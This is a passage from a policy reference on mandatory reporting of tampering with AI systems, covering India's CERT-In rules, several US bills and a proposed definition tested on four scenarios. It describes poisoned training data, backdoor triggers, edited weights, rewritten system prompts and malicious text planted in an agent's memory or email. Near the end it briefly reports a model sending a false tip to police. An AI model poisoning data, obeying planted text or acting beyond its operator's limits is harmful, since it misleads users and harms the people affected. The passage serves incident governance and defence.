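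The FAQs define an incident as a "real or suspected" event that violates a security policy and leads to, among other things, unauthorized changes to data. A lender that suspects poisoning must therefore report it even without proof. The rule also works well for rented models, because any organization that notices an incident must report it and can't avoid that duty through a confidentiality clause or a contract that assigns the reporting to someone else. CERT-In can then help the victim and issue advisories to other organizations.

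Read literally, though, the item covers far more than tampering. "Environment manipulation" presumably includes evasion, such as putting stickers on a road sign, which doesn't change any part of the AI system. A user who tries to get a chatbot to break its rules is arguably engaged in suspicious activity affecting an AI application. A popular chatbot must receive many such attempts every day, and CERT-In surely doesn't want a report of each one.

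Law firms complained about this breadth at the time. Trilegal's *2022 CERT-In Directions on Reporting Cyber Incidents* found it unclear what the listed incidents involve. Alston & Bird said the duty doesn't depend on severity or actual impact, so a company that notices a fake copy of its mobile app may have to report it within six hours even if the app has harmed nobody. Linklaters' *India* called the new rules onerous and noted that the earlier ones had listed 11 kinds of incident and imposed a more relaxed reporting duty.

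### Six hours, but for which incidents?

CERT-In's answer to this criticism was to narrow the deadline. According to the FAQs, the six hours apply to a listed incident only if it also meets at least one of these criteria:

- It is a severe incident on public information infrastructure.
- It is a data breach or data leak.
- It is a large-scale or very frequent kind of incident, such as an intrusion into a computer or website.
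- It affects human safety.

The FAQs give no deadline in hours for anything else, though they mention an older duty to report "as early as possible". This sensibly keeps six-hour reports about fake apps out of the system, but it also brings back the priorities that make other reporting rules miss tampering. Any theft of customer files is treated as urgent, while model poisoning is urgent only if the attack also meets another condition, such as involving an intrusion or putting people in danger.

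The FAQs aren't a legal document and don't change the directions, so a company that relies on them takes some risk, though probably a small one. The maximum penalty in 2022 was a year in prison, a fine of 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time) or both, and CERT-In said it would use this power only when a company deliberately failed to comply. Both documents date from before the duty took effect, so they show what CERT-In wanted but not how many companies have reported an attack on a model.

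Six hours is little time to investigate tampering, and a developer may by then know almost nothing except that a checksum doesn't match. CERT-In accepts incomplete reports and lets companies add to them later, which makes the deadline much easier to meet, but the staff who write the report will often also be trying to contain the attack.

The directions also require organizations to keep system logs for a rolling 180 days. In the example timeline for Scenario B, the attacker added false records on January 12, so the lender could delete the relevant logs starting on July 11, two months before its review found anything odd. India's rule would have clearly required the lender to report the attack, but it would not have improved the lender's chance of learning who did it.

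| Scenario | Must someone report it in India? | Do the six hours apply, going by the FAQs? |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Political claim added to a chatbot's system prompt | Yes, if the change was malicious or suspicious | Probably, if an outsider broke in; doubtful for an employee's edit |
| **B.** Poisoned credit-scoring model | Yes, once the lender suspects an attack | Probably, if the attacker broke into the lender's systems; doubtful if the bad data came through a supplier |
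| **C.** Edited weights of an unreleased model | Yes, if Indian law applies to the developer | Probably, as an intrusion |
| **D.** Text planted in a company agent's memory | Yes on a literal reading | Probably not, unless it was part of a large campaign |

The change to Grok's prompt in February 2025 would be a borderline case of Scenario A. According to xAI, the employee meant well, so the edit wasn't obviously "malicious" or "suspicious". But it was an unauthorized change to data, which fits the FAQs' general definition of an incident.

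In Scenario C, the developer's servers and staff are in California, so it is unclear whether India can require anything of it. CERT-In claims that the directions apply to "any entity whatsoever". A developer that already serves Indian customers would be unwise to ignore that claim, but it could fairly argue that an attack on an unreleased model in another country has no connection with India.

### Borrowed channels and their triggers

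India added attacks on AI to a reporting system it had built for ordinary cyberattacks. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that reusing systems in this way is common. They examined rules in 20 jurisdictions, including India and the EU but not the US or China. Ten had no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. Among the rest, India, Israel and South Korea mostly sent such reports through existing channels set up for purposes such as fighting financial crime or handling cyberattacks.

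Schwab and colleagues write that a borrowed channel "inherits the trigger it was built for". If an AI incident involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, as in Scenario A, nobody may have to report it, however serious it is.

However, an authority can keep its reporting channel and change what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious. South Korea's voluntary guidelines ask financial companies to report when an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system may be about to occur. CERT-In did something similar when it added AI to its list of reportable incidents. It still requires an attack or something that looks like one, which is mostly the right condition for tampering.

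Schwab and colleagues also conclude that no AI provider outside the EU currently has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. The 2022 directions appear to contradict this, since they bind any company whose model someone attacks. The discrepancy probably arises because the study looked for duties to report serious harm caused by general-purpose AI, while CERT-In's rule covers attacks whether or not they do harm. The study also found no binding duty to report near misses, yet an Indian company that found its model poisoned and repaired it before anyone used it would apparently have to report the attack.

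### Two bills from 2024

The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a 2024 House bill, distinguished attacks from accidents. Werner (2024), in *U.S. House Introduces AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, explains that AI security incidents involved malicious exploitation, while AI safety incidents were malfunctions or unintended outputs that caused harm. Tampering would therefore have counted as a security incident even before anyone was injured.

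But the bill proposed only voluntary reporting. NIST would have written guidelines with CISA and other agencies and, within three years, advised Congress on whether to make the system permanent. The bill never got out of committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill from the same year, defined security incidents by risk, including events that made it easier for an outsider to manipulate an AI system and so undermine its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An intrusion that gave someone the ability to rewrite McKinsey's prompts might have qualified even if the intruder didn't change them. That bill, too, relied on voluntary reports and lapsed.

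### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make reporting mandatory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it went to two House committees. The details below come from the July text, which Trahan has since revised.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but unlike those laws, it does not require a death or injury in its clauses on weights and loss of control. A frontier developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The report would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could request copies. Members of the public could also submit reports, so an employee or outside researcher could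 report an incident if the company did not.

The bill has larger penalties than the state laws. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The bill's minimum requirements for a report's contents are as limited as those in the state laws, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. The reporting provisions again do not require anyone to warn other developers.

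The sponsors' summary of the bill leaves out modification, the part of the clause on weights that matters most for tampering. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the clause as covering "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights". That wording doesn't cover an employee who is allowed to open the weights and secretly changes them, because the employee hasn't gained unauthorized access or copied anything. The bill covers this case because the change itself is unauthorized. A court would go by the bill, but the omission suggests how easily people think of an attack on a model as theft.

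**Scenario C** would clearly require a report under the July text, within 72 hours of the developer finding that someone had altered the file. The developer's only real argument against reporting would be that the bill covers models "made available or used" in commerce, and an unreleased model is neither. That argument is weak because the bill calls for developers to state whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if it covered only released models.

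The bill would do no more than the state laws for **Scenario B** or **Scenario D**, because the lender's model isn't a frontier model and the planted memory isn't part of any model's weights. In **Scenario A**, one could argue that a developer loses control of its chatbot when another person rewrites the instructions. This argument is stronger under the bill than under the state laws, because the July text doesn't require an injury. Still, "loss of control" seems to refer more naturally to a model that escapes human control than to one that obeys the wrong person.

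In July the bill's sponsors wanted one national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk, to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The revised bill instead leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Other proposals

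Another House text, the June *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), treats attacks on weights in more detail. It covers evidence that weights have been "exfiltrated or materially compromised", as well as attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success. "Materially compromised" seems to fit altered weights. Because of the word "materially", a developer has a reason to leave out trivial changes, which it doesn't have under the FRONTIER Act's July text. But in Scenario C, where the developer doesn't yet know what the edit does, it could also say that it has evidence only of a changed file, not of a material compromise.

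A bipartisan "kill switch" bill in the House would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In tampering cases, preserving these records may be as useful as the report itself, because a developer that restores a clean copy of the model and deletes the altered one destroys the best evidence of what the attacker wanted.

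Two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, are more ambitious. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider both proposals the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws.

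The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes undisclosed tampering a bigger problem, because if someone alters the weights after the regulator evaluates them, the public is using a model that nobody approved. The regulator could keep a checksum of the version it tested, but that would help only if somebody regularly checked the version in use against it and had to report a mismatch.

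The White House already has its own framework for overseeing advanced models before release but hasn't published it. Axios' *Scoop* reports that officials presented the final version to companies at a meeting in early August 2026 and didn't let them photograph it. People familiar with the framework told Axios that it contains no process for companies to report incidents publicly. It could still provide for confidential reports, which would be better suited to a detailed account of a successful attack. But one source said that the framework's definition of a covered model more or less relies on companies to know when they are building one. A developer that wanted to avoid disclosing that a model had been altered could start by deciding that the model wasn't covered.

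## What a reportable behavioral compromise should be

The newest official US definition of an AI incident excludes tampering. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for developers on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. Under a footnote, actions that result from a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, because the attacker directed them. Tampering would instead fit the guidance's definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which the system is the target.

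Separating the two makes sense because an agent that breaks out by itself needs a different fix from one that someone has poisoned. But it also puts tampering back under cybersecurity reporting rules, which have the gaps described earlier.

A more specialized scheme comes closer. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, asked twelve practitioners what a report of an attack on an AI system should contain. The European standards body ETSI adopted the resulting taxonomy as the basis for a reporting standard. The taxonomy has fields for the system prompt, weights, training data and code, but an event qualifies as an AI security incident only if it leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. Scenario C, in which someone alters an unreleased model, would therefore not qualify.

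### A proposed definition

The following definition is this reference's own proposal. No law or standard contains it.

> A reportable behavioral compromise is an unauthorized change to a part of an AI system that determines its outputs, or credible evidence of such a change. The change must have altered, or could have altered, behavior that people rely on, and the system must meet a threshold of reach or importance.

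Each element needs testing, because a loose reading of any of them would let in thousands of trivial events or leave out one of the cases that matter.

### Who can authorize a change?

An employee may have access to a system prompt without permission to change it, as xAI said of the Grok edit in May 2025. A change should therefore count as authorized only if it was approved beforehand through the organization's approval process. If a manager could approve an edit afterward, a company could reclassify embarrassing tampering as company policy.

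Who can authorize a change to an AI system depends on which part is being changed. The developer can authorize a change to the weights, the company that runs a chatbot can authorize a change to its prompt, and a user can authorize a note in their own assistant's memory. A vendor that updates a rented model overnight is entitled to do so, even if the change annoys its customers.

The hardest case is a secret change by the system's owner. Suppose the head of a chatbot company orders a political slant and tells nobody outside the company. The definition leaves this out if the change goes through the company's own approval process, even though users get the same answers as in Scenario A and have the same reason to object. If it were included, an authority would have to decide what a company's own product ought to say, and few people would want a cybersecurity agency to do that. A duty to publish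 system prompts would deal with secret slants more directly. The definition still covers an executive who tells an engineer to skip a required review.

This test favors companies with weak rules. If a company lets any engineer edit the prompt, no engineer's edit is unauthorized. A law could limit the problem by setting a minimum standard, such as a second person's recorded approval for any change to a widely used system.

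A change can be unauthorized without being hostile, as when an engineer loads the wrong file. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy includes whether somebody deliberately attacked the system, which is useful to know but can take months to establish. If the duty to report depended on malice, an operator could put off reporting until it had proof. The operator should report an unauthorized change while the cause is unknown, and close the case with a single line once it can show that the change was a mistake.

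### Which parts count?

A fixed list of system parts would soon be out of date. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy doesn't cover agents. Pustozerova and colleagues add a longer list for agents, which includes everything an agent reads and writes, the tools it calls and the messages it exchanges with other agents. A law would be safer if it covered any stored material that the system uses to produce its outputs and gave a list only as examples. Filters that block or rewrite answers would count, since users see only what gets through them, but settings for a test would not.

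The definition also needs to say what counts as part of the system. A document store that the operator maintains is part of an agent, but a web page that the agent happens to read isn't. Public training data is harder to classify because anyone may publish a web page without asking an AI developer, yet the page helps to determine the model's outputs once the developer copies it into a dataset. The developer agreed to take in ordinary web text, but it seems fair to say that it didn't agree to take in text planted to alter its model. Motive does matter in this one case, because a blogger whose honest mistakes end up in a model's answers hasn't tampered with anything.

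### Does the change have to last?

To exclude one-off tricks, the definition should cover only changes that could affect exchanges other than the one in which the attacker made them. A planted memory meets this requirement, as does an instruction hidden in a long-running team chat.

This exclusion can leave out serious incidents. An agent could read one malicious email, send a company's money to a stranger and behave normally a minute later. The loss might be far worse than the overpriced contract in Scenario D. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the manipulated text may not survive the incident, but the flaw that let the email control the agent remains. Bieringer and colleagues describe flaws and incidents separately, because one flaw can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several flaws. A one-off trick that exposes a serious flaw would be better reported as a flaw.

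### How much evidence is enough?

"Credible evidence" should mean a concrete sign that part of the system has changed and that no approved change explains it. A checksum mismatch or a database log of an unknown user editing the prompt would be enough. Strange output alone would not be enough, since it can have many innocent causes, but it is a good reason to check.

A company that keeps neither a trusted copy of its prompts nor a log of edits may be unable to tell whether an intruder rewrote them. It could then truthfully say that it had no evidence of tampering. To avoid rewarding poor records, the law should treat a known intrusion as credible evidence of tampering if the intruder could have made changes, unless the operator can show that nothing changed. Under this rule, McKinsey would have had to report CodeWall's access to Lilli's database unless it could show that nobody had altered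 the prompts.

LaRoche (2026) criticizes the three state laws on frontier AI in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* because they require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. In a tampering case, that omission can mean that no one ever learns the cause. In the example timeline for Scenario B, 281 days passed between the attack and the test that identified the bad data, longer than the six months for which the lender kept its access logs.

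Pustozerova and colleagues would have operators store everything an agent processes in a tamper-proof form. They accept that this conflicts with privacy rules that favor keeping less data, but don't resolve the conflict. For most cases of tampering, it would be enough to record who changed which part, when, and with whose approval, and to keep a checksum or trusted copy of each version. This record takes up little space and contains little personal information, so an operator could reasonably keep it for as long as the model is in use. An operator that finds an unexplained change should also save the altered version before restoring a clean one.

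US officials are encouraging better records without requiring them. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs. On December 3, 2026, the Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its people and its AI did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo creates no new legal duty, but companies that expect this scrutiny have a reason to keep reliable records.

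### Comparing thresholds

The table compares five possible thresholds. It assumes that a million people a day use the chatbot in Scenario A.

| Threshold | A. Altered chatbot prompt | B. Poisoned credit model | C. Edited frontier weights | D. Planted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual harm** | Hard to show | Met, but only after months | Not met | Perhaps, if the contract was overpriced |
| **Financial materiality** | Depends on the company's size | Depends on likely lawsuits | Depends on whether a release is late | Probably not met |
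| **Capacity to cause harm** | Arguable | Met | Met | Met, for one company |
| **Number of users and length of exposure** | Met | Met only if the number is low | Not met | Not met |
| **Importance of the task** | Arguable | Met | Met, if dangerous abilities count | Arguable |

Capacity to cause harm is the criterion closest to what a reporting rule should cover, but it is too vague to use alone. Almost any altered system could harm somebody, and an operator that has just found a changed file can't tell how much harm the change could cause.

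People also classify harm inconsistently. Three members of Bieringer's team used the team's taxonomy to label the same five incidents. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, their agreement averaged 0.71, and they disagreed most about harm. Two of the three had much less background in that subject, and five incidents is a very small sample. Still, the result supports basing the threshold on facts an operator can look up.

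The number of users is easy to look up, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. If a million people use a chatbot evenly through the day and the operator removes a slanted prompt after 30 minutes, about 21,000 people would have used the altered version. In Scenario B, only 700 people from the targeted group applied for loans in seven months. A threshold of 500 people would make the lender's case reportable, but the chatbot would pass it in less than a minute.

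A workable threshold would therefore combine reach and importance. An unauthorized change would meet it if at least one of these is true:

- The altered system reached, or would soon have reached, more than 10,000 people.
- The system makes or strongly influences decisions about individual people's health, safety, credit, jobs or legal rights.
- The change affects a frontier model, released or not, in a copy that the developer uses for real work or plans to release.

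The figure of 10,000 is illustrative, and any number would be partly arbitrary. The last condition excludes an experimental copy that a researcher alters without permission and deletes the same afternoon.

Many small changes with one cause should count together. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs or affects many separate deployments is one incident or many. For tampering, a practical answer is to count by cause. A provider could file one report for a planted prompt, however many memories it altered.

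Nobody knows how often tampering happens, so an authority might still get too many reports. The definition does exclude the events likely to be most common, such as attempts to trick a chatbot in one conversation. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving agencies limited power to adjust what companies must report, since some kinds of event become less informative once people understand them. An overloaded authority could then raise the threshold without waiting for a new statute.

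### A short notice, then a full report

The first tier would be an early notice, due within 72 hours of credible evidence. It would cover which part changed, when the operator found out, whether the altered version is still in use, and who else may use the same component. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer to the last two questions. Some early readers of Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy called it bureaucratic because it required information that the person reporting didn't have or the company didn't want to share. That complaint is fair for a notice due within three days, but weaker for a report due a month later.

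The full report would be due 30 days after the notice, with updates if the investigation continued. A detailed taxonomy is useful at this stage. The report should identify the exact model version, the sources of its data, weights and code, what changed, who had access and which defenses failed. Some of Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face attack also apply to tampering, including how long detection took, whether similar incidents had happened before and what remains uncertain.

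One of Bieringer and colleagues' questions is whether the incident could affect other AI systems. Of all the answers, this one would help other operators most, but it is also among the hardest to give. The people who tested the taxonomy disagreed about it, and no standard method exists for assessing it.

Deadlines can speed up reporting only after a company has detected an incident. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Nobody had tampered with the model, but the case illustrates the limit of deadlines, because most of the delay came before detection, when a 72-hour deadline would not yet have started.

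A reporting duty should therefore come with minimum checks. Operators could compare the weights with a trusted checksum whenever the system loads them, and compare the prompts in use with the approved text every day. Both checks require few resources. Companies that use models to evaluate people should also break down test results by group, which would have exposed the problem in Scenario B before the model was used to decide any applications.

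### Who should report

The developer of a model and the company that deploys it often have different parts of the evidence. US officials haven't settled what each should do. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces findings from an event with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work.

Under a simple rule, whichever company first has credible evidence would send the early notice and tell the other company. The company that controls the altered part would then have to file the full report, and the other would have to supply what it knows. If a lender rents its credit model from a vendor, the lender might send the notice after finding a pattern in its loan refusals, and the vendor would report on the training data. A shared case number would let the authority combine the two accounts.

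Aviation and medicine both offer evidence for collecting reports from several sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff contributed 7% of them and added information to another 7% that others had reported. A bird strike is much easier to recognize than a poisoned dataset, so AI reporting is unlikely to reach 91%. Wei and Heim also cite an emergency room study in which medical staff identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers helped too.

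AI companies also rely on people to notice problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Outsiders were the first to publicize the problems with Grok, Amazon Q and Lilli.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from the Georgetown University research center CSET, recommends combining three channels: mandatory reports from organizations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary reports for serious tampering. The proposed definition would determine what organizations must report. The voluntary channels could cover near misses, such as an unused flaw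 that would have let an outsider rewrite a prompt.

CSET also recommends an independent board, like those in transportation, to investigate significant incidents. It would be especially useful for data poisoning, which companies may not investigate fully on their own.

Companies could reasonably object that they already have to send similar reports to several authorities. A bank in Scenario B might have to report under financial, privacy and AI laws at once, and a separate form would be hard to justify. A better approach would be to add a few questions about altered AI components to existing forms, and to accept a report filed under another law if it identifies the part that changed. That condition is needed because a data breach notice doesn't have to mention the model. In the US, CISA could cover much of this by stating in the final CIRCIA rule that an unauthorized change of this kind is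 a substantial loss of integrity.

### Protecting companies that report, and what they report

A company that checks its models every week will find more tampering than one that never looks, and if it reports honestly it may appear less secure. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports. That could work for statistics and near misses, but not for an early notice, because the authority has to know which company to contact.

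Pustozerova and colleagues offer EU aviation as a model. Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports, and supports a "just culture" in which people aren't punished for honest mistakes. They take this as proof that a duty to report is compatible with leniency toward whoever reports. The comparison is imperfect because just culture mainly protects individual staff, such as pilots and mechanics, while an AI incident report would come from a company.

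A more limited protection might suit companies better. Courts and regulators could not use the report itself as proof of fault, but they could still use the logs and other evidence behind it. The reporting law would penalize companies for late or false reports and for skipping the minimum checks. Applicants the lender wrongly refused could still sue, and a company would gain nothing by not looking for tampering.

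Pustozerova and colleagues explain that reports can also help attackers in ways besides describing a technique that works. Someone could attack a company just to make it disclose confidential details in its report, or design an attack that the reporting form would fail to capture. A person who files carefully chosen reports might also be able to work out details of a competitor's incident from published totals. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller amount it should disclose, and prefer fixed categories to free text in standardized reports.

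The authority should keep full reports confidential and send other operators only what they need to check their own systems, such as the affected versions, a checksum or the name of a contaminated dataset. For a backdoor, the warning may have to include the trigger phrase, so that operators can search past conversations for it. But if anyone can download the model, nobody can recall every copy, and attackers who see the warning could use the trigger to exploit the copies still in use. The authority would have to decide case by case. It could sometimes give the phrase only to the largest operators, though smaller ones would then remain exposed without knowing it.

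### The definition applied

**Scenario A** requires a report because someone changed the chatbot's prompt without approval, and the altered version would have reached more than 10,000 people even if the operator had removed it within minutes. The full report could be a page long, with the old and new text and an explanation of how the edit got past review. If the company had approved the political claim through its normal process, this definition would not require a report, however much users disliked the claim.

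In **Scenario B**, the lender should report because its model makes decisions about credit. The evidence became credible on October 20, when retraining without one batch of data closed the gap. The notice would be due on October 23 and the full report on November 22. The lender wouldn't have to prove an attack first, and it wouldn't matter whether the false records described real borrowers. The longer retention period would also have preserved the record of who added the batch. If the lender used that record to trace the problem to a supplier's clerical error, it could close the case.

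The developer in **Scenario C** should send a notice within 72 hours of finding that no approved change explains the new weights. Although the model is unreleased, the developer plans to release it and relies on the weights being the ones it trained. If the developer still does not know what the edit does a month later, the full report should say so, and the developer should keep the altered file in isolation for further tests.

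**Scenario D** requires no report from the company whose executive received the planted text. The change affected one person, and choosing a cloud provider isn't a decision about anyone's health, credit or rights. The company could still report it voluntarily. If enough customers did, the assistant's provider might discover that the same text had reached more than 10,000 users, and it would then have to file one report for all of them. A single planted note about medication in a patient's health assistant would be enough to require a report.

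An unauthorized edit shouldn't be reportable if it is harmless and the organization can confirm that. Suppose a hospital group's chatbot answers medical questions for two million patients, and an employee edits its system prompt without approval so that it greets people with "Hi" instead of "Hello". The edit changes the outputs, reaches far more than 10,000 people and affects a system that deals with health, but no patient relies on the greeting. The hospital can also read the whole edit and confirm that nothing else changed. If the same employee had altered a few of the model's weights and said that only the greeting was affected, the hospital couldn't confirm that and should send a notice.
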